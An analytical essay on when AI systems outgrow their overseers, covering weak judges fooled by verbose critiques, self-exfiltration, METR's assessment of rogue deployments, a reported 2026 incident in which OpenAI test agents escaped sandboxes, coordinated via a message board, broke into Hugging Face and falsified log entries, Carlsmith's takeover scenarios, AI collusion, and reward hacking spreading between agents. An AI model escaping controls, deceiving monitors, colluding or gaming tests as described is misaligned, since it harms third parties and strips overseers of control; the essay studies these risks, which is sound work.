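A system is harder to judge when it is trained on the judge's scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker Gemini model that judged its answers. The rewards kept rising, but after a while the answers got worse because the system had learned what the judge would accept. Anyone who looked only at the judge's scores would have missed the decline.

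They then also trained the model to critique its own solutions. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded according to the true answers. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic that was meant to help the judge fooled it by writing longer and longer critiques, and won almost every time because the judge was impressed by length.

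Debate also helps human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar science and technology in front of non-experts. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten answers wrong. Hearing from a single AI advocate did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse.

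Other formats may work better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative procedure for resolving disagreements between two stronger models made weak judges more accurate than debate did in 10 of 12 conditions.

### Is checking work easier than producing it?

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI much smarter than its overseers could be dangerous just through outputs that people look at. He says that such a system considers options its overseers would never think of, and that its outputs act on a world they only partly understand. He argues that if you could trace all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century who receive a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part of it and still not see why cold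 air comes out, because they don't know the physics. He thinks we also understand human minds badly, so a superintelligence could manipulate us in ways we wouldn't understand even if we saw the strategy.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to say that humans couldn't verify an AI's contributions to something like alignment research (disagreement 19). He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." If so, overseers can remain useful long after they can no longer do the work themselves.

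Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check, and that a team might need years to write the code for Instagram although anyone can quickly tell whether the site works. But the difficulty of checking depends heavily on what the overseer is checking for. A visitor to Instagram can see that the site loads but can't tell whether somebody has left a back door in it.

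John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, considers this the main source of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that most things in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator, are bad in ways he never noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers don't fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them. He expects the same problem with alignment research that people delegate to AI, because they don't know what to look for. One commenter replied that a buyer doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that leaves them better off, and that a sensible overseer would assign tasks that are easy to check. That seems right about refrigerators, but it is less reassuring about AI if the one flaw the overseer misses is the one that matters.

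Describing the checking task exactly resolves part of this dispute. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually easy, since one can run the attack and see whether it works. An AI critic could therefore turn a hard check into an easy one, as long as it can report what it finds and does so. Some flaws are still hard to point to. *Critical or Compliant* (2025) found that both people and models had the most trouble detecting omissions in a chain of reasoning.

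Measurements give each side some support. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in proofs that three leading models wrote for olympiad-style problems, then asked each model to grade its own proofs. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, as Christiano would predict. But the weaker models in the study were almost useless as graders because they marked nearly every step as correct.

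Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the strength of the model being checked. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves and made other obvious slips, while strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it, so their answers looked correct.

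These findings are compatible. For a model of any given ability, checking work can be easier than producing it, but a checker can still fail when the producer is sufficiently more capable. Christiano's claim implies that overseers can be somewhat less capable than the system they check, but it doesn't specify how much less, and the threshold depends on the size of that gap. The mistakes in both studies were also unintentional. A system trying to mislead its overseers could choose where to put its errors, so the gap at which oversight still works may be smaller.

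How well people can evaluate an AI's work probably varies a lot between subjects. Carlsmith doubts, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, that even well-assisted crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory. He thinks conceptual alignment research may be harder to evaluate than experiments, because having people think about an argument is a comparatively weak test of it. He suggests judging the process as well as the output, by studying how an AI behaves on tasks that people can check and working out whether it will behave the same way on tasks they can't. This requires ruling out that the AI behaves well only where it expects misbehavior to be caught.

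Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AIs doing this research could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even without intending to deceive or sabotage. Christiano's claim looks strongest for questions that a test can settle, such as whether an attack on a program succeeds, but a test can seldom settle whether a new AI is safe to run.

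### What a system can do once it exceeds its overseers

Once a system can reliably get bad work past its overseers, their approval is no longer good evidence that it is well behaved, because a misaligned system that seeks approval will get it too. Corrections also become unreliable, since overseers can only correct what they notice. Further training may make the system better at pleasing them and worse at its job, as happened with the weak judge in the Gemini experiment.

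This is serious for anyone who hopes to learn from failures before the first critical try, because people can't learn from failures they don't see. Christiano thinks researchers can study deceptive behavior in advance. But he accepts that people who fail to solve deception won't notice the other problems, and he expects that failure to be fatal eventually. The overseers' threshold is the level X from the first section, at which a scheming AI can avoid detection. It may be far below the level at which AIs could take over.

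A system above X but below that higher level can do real damage through its work, like the code-writing system in the first section, but that doesn't give it control of anything else. Engels and colleagues don't make this distinction when they propose that more realistic versions of their games could be used to estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. A Guard that misses a backdoor loses the game, but the consequences of the backdoor depend on defenders outside the game.

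Yudkowsky would reply that people are among those defenders. An AI that could steer anyone who reads its output might get an engineer to open whatever the security team had locked. In that case, an AI that exceeded its overseers would be close to exceeding everyone. But steering people this way would take far more ability than getting a bad proof past a tired reviewer. The experiments on judges measure only whether they reach wrong verdicts, so they are evidence that an AI can fool overseers about the work in front of them, not that it can make them do whatever it wants.

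## Compared with its developer's security

A system that gets a bad proof past a tired reviewer is still running on its developer's computers, and the developer can still switch it off. A system crosses the next threshold, exceeding its developer's security, if it could act outside the developer's control despite the developer's precautions.

| What the system does | What has to fail first | What the developer can still do |
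|---|---|---|
| Runs unauthorized copies of itself inside the company | Limits on who can start programs, and monitoring of the company's own computers | Shut the copies down, once it finds them |
| Breaks into outside systems while running inside the company | Limits on internet access, and the outsiders' own security | Shut the system down, but not undo the damage |
| Copies its weights out and runs elsewhere | Protection of the weights, and monitoring of outgoing data | Ask the owners of other computers for help |

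A system may be capable of a rogue deployment inside the company but not of self-exfiltration, so "the developer's security" covers several thresholds.

### Leike's argument about self-exfiltration

By 2023 researchers were testing language models for the ability to replicate themselves, help build weapons, persuade people and find security flaws. In a post that year called *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that the list should also include self-exfiltration, a model's ability to steal its own weights.

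Leike's rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once it runs on someone else's, the developer may still legally own it but can do little more than contact the server operators, who may not answer. Leike also thinks an escape would probably be irreversible, because copies of the weights are easy to make and hard to track down.

A model that can get past its developer's security will not necessarily leave, but the developer must then rely on the model's alignment, rather than on security, to keep it in place. The ability also gives thieves a new way to steal the model, because an employee or an intruder could tell it to copy itself out.

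Leike did not expect an escape to be catastrophic in itself. An escaped model would need many specialized chips and world-class skill in machine learning to keep up with newer models, and without them it would slowly fall behind. It might settle for earning enough to pay its cloud computing bills, perhaps through crime, or try to sabotage efforts to police runaway AI. Criminals might also steal it. These outcomes would be bad enough to be worth preventing, but much less severe than the disempowerment of humanity.

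The required skill is less of an obstacle now than in 2023, because AI agents do a good deal of the engineering at AI companies. The chips are still hard to get without anyone noticing.

### The same model at two companies

In the worked example from the second section, the AI has 100 points and gains 10 each quarter. Suppose two companies run identical copies of it. Security starts at 105 points at the lax company and 140 at the strict one, and both gain 5 a quarter. By quarter 5 the AI has 150 points. It could escape from the lax company, whose security has reached 130, but not from the strict one, which has reached 165. The AI catches up with the lax company's security in quarter 1 and the strict company's in quarter 8.

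The model is the same at both companies, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether it is above this threshold. The tester also has to examine the company. If the developer publishes the weights, this barrier does not exist.

A company can secure the same model more strictly in some places than in others. It might run the model behind filters and monitors for customers while its researchers test it with fewer of both. The threshold for calling the model dangerous then depends on the least secure place where the company runs it.

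Leike noticed that when security is better, the models that do escape will be more capable. In the example, the first model to escape from the lax company has 110 points, and the first to escape from the strict one has 180. This is a reason to prepare for more capable escaped models, but not to be lax, because the 180-point model would escape from the lax company too.

### METR's assessment of four companies

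*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this threshold at real companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), along with non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and how much security such a deployment could withstand.

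It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. A danger threshold is defined for a system that does make the attempt, so it depends only on means and opportunity, while motive affects how likely an attempt is.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that where progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, skills a system needs to hide from a security team. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no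 agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Monitoring systems had caught many real cases of bad behavior, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately. The most capable models of the time still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

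METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

A company's security has at least two levels, depending on whether anyone is looking for a problem. In early 2026, AI agents could plausibly match everyday security at these companies, but they still fell short of the security at a company on alert.

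METR acknowledged limits on its independence. The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. They could also redact or anonymize non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn that a small rogue deployment was plausible but not at which company it would have been easiest. That information matters here because this threshold depends on whose security the system has to beat.

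METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had published no second round by early December. Its work that autumn was narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

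### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, four months after METR's assessment window closed, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, got out of a test and broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents.

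Both companies have published accounts. So has METR, which sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was subject to redaction by OpenAI, and its scope excluded the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Most of the evidence about who noticed and how they responded therefore comes from the companies, although the count of agents comes from outside investigators.

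| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which becomes a message board |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the same service |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| July 4–6 | The service crashes, and OpenAI finds the compromise and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
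| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
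| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because there was so much material to read. It acknowledged that these agents made mistakes and that it could not rule out being misled by a model that had taken part in the attack.

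The agents tried to escape because they were stuck on their tasks, not for the sake of escaping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer to their task through a shortcut, but believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

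The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical".

### Who noticed, and how it ended

Hugging Face was the first to recognize the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its monitoring software flagged the compromise, using language models to separate real signals from the daily noise of security data. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

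Hugging Face also had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

The containment may have been partly luck. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, around the start of July 12, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified. METR does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face had already dropped substantially by the time the company cut off access.

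OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble without understanding them. Its technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, says that one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not understand what the message board meant. On July 17, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

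Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded quickly. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. They stopped the test and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By July 23, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights. Staff later found one more version running and stopped it on July 29.

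### Which barriers failed and which held

The sandboxes failed because they all depended on one service with flaws nobody had known about. Hugging Face's servers had unknown flaws too, and some of its users had left working credentials on public pages. OpenAI's alarms went off, but its procedures for acting on them failed.

Other barriers held. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software, and a change the agents proposed to its private source code never went into use. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents did gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on July 19, but neither company reported that the agents had copied out any model's weights. The computers where agents carry out their tasks are usually separate from the ones that run the model, so an agent that controls the first would usually still have to break into the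 second to reach the weights.

The two investigations differ on how reliable OpenAI's records were. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it. All were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. Still, OpenAI's assurance looks too strong unless its monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

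The agents clearly got past OpenAI's security for this test, at least in reaching outside systems. It is less clear whether they formed a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started every run, so the agents had permission to operate, but nobody had approved their joint project or knew its extent. By Leike's rule of thumb, OpenAI controlled its models throughout because they never left its servers. It could have switched them off at any time between July 8 and July 20, but it did not know that it needed to, so its control did not help Hugging Face.

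This fits METR's earlier assessment fairly well. The agents got past everyday security but could not withstand a company determined to shut them down. But they were more persistent than "small" and "not highly robust" might suggest. After OpenAI cleaned up the shared service on July 5 and 6, agents were back on the internet within two days. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, which shows that ending a run does not undo the access it has created for later agents.

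### The same agents under stricter security

OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and had never applied others to internal tests. The incident therefore allows a rough comparison between strict and lax security at a single company.

OpenAI later repeated the tests with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the attack. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system was not running during the original tests,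 although the agents wrote down their plans openly.

The first of these results does not show that the agents would have been below the threshold. Instructions to stay within bounds make a model less likely to try to exceed them, but the threshold concerns what happens if it tries. The reviewer and the monitor are better evidence, since they could stop an agent that was trying. But OpenAI had tuned its monitor to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

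### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have broken into outside systems during tests. SecurityWeek reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had already found three other break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a batch that included this one. The company found that batch in August while collecting material for METR.

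Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find that staff had set up some sandboxes wrongly and that models had used the mistakes. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

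An assessor who studied only the design of Anthropic's sandbox would have rated its security too highly, because the openings came from how people had configured it. How long a company takes to notice a problem may be a better guide. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents to an intrusion that began when they got back onto the internet on July 8. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. A system trying to copy out its weights would probably need much less time than that.

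### After a system gets out

If a system copies its weights to computers outside its developer's control, the developer cannot switch off the escaped copy, read its reasoning or limit its permissions. The developer still has its own copy, which could help others predict what the escaped copy will do, but it has no more authority than anybody else over the computers where the escaped copy runs.

How much harm follows depends on the people and systems outside the developer. Hugging Face's own defenses cut the agents off a week before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Hugging Face is an AI company, and its staff could set up a large model on their own computers when the commercial ones refused to help. Many organizations could not have done this.

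Leike's point about stronger escapees matters less the faster such defenses improve. In the worked example, civilization starts at 200 points. If it gains 7 points a quarter, it is 97 points ahead of the AI when the AI can first escape from the lax company, in quarter 1, but only 76 points ahead when the AI can first escape from the strict company, in quarter 8. If civilization gains 10 points a quarter, it is 100 points ahead in both cases, and the stronger escapee is no more dangerous to the world than the weaker one.

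## Compared with rival AI systems

A system that escapes its developer's control will encounter other AI systems, some of which may be about as capable. An AI that could have robbed any bank in 2025 might fail against banks defended by an equally capable AI. If other AIs hold a system in check this way, its danger depends more on its lead over them than on its absolute capability. That is why the AI in the worked example never overtakes its rivals acting together.

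Rival AIs protect only the people they work for, however. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model that trails the leaders, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Several companies had stronger models, but those models don't protect someone whose browser still lacks the fixes. An AI can do this kind of harm without a lead, though it would need either a large lead or its rivals' cooperation to become so powerful that nothing could check it.

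### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, a score of 150, so the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 1.6 points a month. At that pace, the five-point lead is about three months of progress, which is roughly how close Kokotajlo hoped several companies would be to the front.

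OpenAI responded within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) has its own index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Fable 5.2 at 65, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Anthropic therefore leads OpenAI by 3 points and Google by 5. Three weeks earlier it led OpenAI by 1 and Google by 8, so these gaps can change a good deal in a month.

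Long leads by a single AI model have become rare. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models if it replaces its top model with a newer one.

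The gaps between larger groups are wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Models with downloadable weights were about four months behind closed ones in Epoch AI's comparison from the first part of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best downloadable model was six or seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

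That last figure may matter more than the others, because an attack depends on particular skills and different systems lead in different skills. Lee pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped Epoch AI's index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall.

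Small leads are also uncertain. In early November, Epoch AI estimated only a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model closest to it.

All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on an unreleased model, and a company's best internal system may be further ahead than its products suggest. The scores also describe one copy of a model at a time, so neither index includes the advantage of a company that has more chips and can run more copies. The published figures are good evidence that the leading products are within a few months of each other, but weaker evidence about the systems that would matter most in a takeover.

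### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

A short lead makes it less likely that a single AI could overpower everyone else, but several AIs might still do it together. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, based on how many AIs a takeover needs and whether they have to cooperate.

| Kind of advantage | AIs have it when | Disaster also requires | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
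|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | That this AI tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and could coordinate to do it | That they all try, together | Harder to avoid, since other AIs will probably be what stops any single AI |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | That they all do so within that period | Harder still, since stopping them from coordinating isn't enough |
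| Long-term correlation | Humanity would lose if a group of AIs all sought power over a long period, even without coordinating | That they all do so over that period | Easier than the short-term kind, since people have time to correct each attempt |

The nanosystem-building AIs on Yudkowsky's list would have a unilateral advantage, because each could kill everyone by itself. Carlsmith thinks most discussions of a first critical try are about this kind of advantage.

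With a coordination advantage, AIs that could not take over alone might do so together. For example, one AI might defend the world's computer networks, another might supervise other AIs, and several more might run weapons for different armies.

AIs could attempt takeovers at about the same time without agreeing to. A war might improve the chances of AIs in several countries at once, and each might seize the systems it runs within a few days, without any contact with the others. One AI's rebellion could also set off others. They might expect to succeed in the confusion, hope for a share of the winnings, or fear that people would tighten control over every AI after catching the first. Carlsmith notes that this blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers, since AIs that had never communicated could end up in one coalition.

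His example of long-term correlation starts with an AI that escapes and copies itself across server farms in one country. Later, another AI does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may already have regained full control. But if they keep failing to regain it, the losses add up until humans have no power left, even if the AIs are fighting each other. A long-term advantage would be the more worrying kind for AIs to have, because even loosely correlated choices would be enough.

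These categories depend on what counts as one AI. Carlsmith treats copies and descendants of a model as a single agent if they work toward the same outcomes in the world, but copies that each aim only at their own survival would be separate agents. A company that uses one copy of a model to guard another may therefore not be using a rival. AIs trained by different companies are separate even if their goals happen to be similar.

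Carlsmith also points out that groups of people already have something like a coordination advantage. No human could take over the world without other humans' help, but a large enough group could. He suggests asking how much of our comfort with this comes from trusting those people's values and how much comes from other factors, such as the difficulty of organizing them. He also suggests asking whether those factors would hold for AIs.

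### Restraining one AI with others

Using rival AIs to keep any one AI from taking over may make it possible for several to take over together. Carlsmith starts from the claim that developers will eventually build an AI, A, so capable that only other powerful AIs, B, C and D, can keep it from being able to take over. For example, stopping an extremely capable hacker may require an equally capable defender, and supervising an assistant whose work no human understands may require another AI that does. But B, C and D then hold much of the power that people are relying on, and if they cooperate with A, the four may be able to take over.

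Suppose, for example, that A has 40 points of power, B, C and D have 30 each, and people without any AI have 20. An attempt succeeds if A's side is stronger than its opponents.

| Who joins A | Who stands aside | A's side | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 40 | 110 | A fails |
| B | Nobody | 70 | 80 | A fails |
| B | D | 70 | 50 | A succeeds |
| B, C and D | Nobody | 130 | 20 | A succeeds |
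| Nobody | B, C and D | 40 | 20 | A succeeds |

In the last case, the other AIs neither help A nor resist it, so A has a unilateral advantage even though B, C and D together are more than twice as strong. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence so far that any agent involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to report or stop the others.

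Carlsmith gives several reasons why people might not need B, C and D. Some defense could come from AI that isn't an agent, such as a program that finds security holes but pursues no goals. Some could come from ordinary technology whose workings people can verify. If defending against a particular attack is much easier than carrying it out, weaker defenders may be enough. Humans can also do part of the work themselves, perhaps one day with enhanced minds. He still thinks people will probably come to depend on powerful AI agents to restrain other agents if AI development continues unabated.

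Even then, the group may not be able to coordinate. B can oppose A without a private way to talk to it, and a plot between them might need channels that people can't monitor or understand. If people deny them such channels, the group could have enough power for a takeover and still lack a coordination advantage. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination may be an important defense against AIs that are only somewhat more capable than humans, and that too few people study it. He thinks it is difficult with highly superintelligent AIs, especially where humans can't follow what they are doing, and he expects some group of AIs to gain a coordination advantage eventually.

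In the example, keeping the AIs apart helps only if B, C and D actively oppose A. It doesn't help if they do nothing, or if each AI rebels when it sees another start. The argument therefore depends on the rivals' goals.

### Whose side rivals would take

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to cooperate with each other. In lethality 34 on the list MIRI published, he argues that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity."

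Lethality 35 applies this to plans for playing AIs off against each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs nanosystems and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that will kill everyone. The designer might also hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence, built to divide the universe between them. A superhuman checker would recognize this code, but a human would not.

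The deal works only if both AIs are misaligned, since a checker that wants what its developers want would not want half the universe turned into staples. The checker must also prefer its half to whatever it could get by reporting the designer. And each AI must be able to reason about the other's code, or at least about what that code is likely to be, well enough to trust its conclusions. Yudkowsky says this ability takes more than human-level intelligence. His argument is therefore compatible with AIs usefully checking each other for a while, and he may disagree with people who rely on rival AIs mostly about how long that lasts.

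The opposing view, raised in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, was that a misaligned AI might do better by siding with humans. Suppose two misaligned AIs agree to overthrow humanity and split everything equally. If humans and one AI could beat the other, the humans could offer that AI 70% to join them. The excluded AI could then offer it 80%. When any two of the three parties can defeat the third, the one left out can always make one of the others a better offer, so the outcome depends largely on whose offers the others believe.

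If Yudkowsky is right, the AIs could verify each other's promises, but humans couldn't tell whether their AI partner meant to leave them the remaining 30%. They also couldn't enforce the deal after the other AI was gone, because their partner would then be stronger than them and would gain by taking everything. The partner might not trust the humans either, since they might shut it down as soon as the emergency was over.

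But some deals between people and an AI need little enforcement. If an AI reveals a back door that a rival AI has planted, people can confirm that it exists, and they keep the benefit even if the AI later breaks its word. Only the AI has to trust its partner, which would be easier if the developer had a record of keeping such promises. Trading with an AI for evidence seems much more realistic than agreeing to divide the world with it. Such trades would work best early on, while people can still check the evidence and act on it.

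### Cheating that spreads between agents

Nobody has tested whether superintelligences would strike such bargains, but there is evidence on the simpler question of whether AI agents copy each other's bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to get around the tests, and to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

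Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The results below are all for gpt-5.6-luna, though they come from several experiments.

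| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat without a label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted", and a teammate's warning | 82% |

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it.

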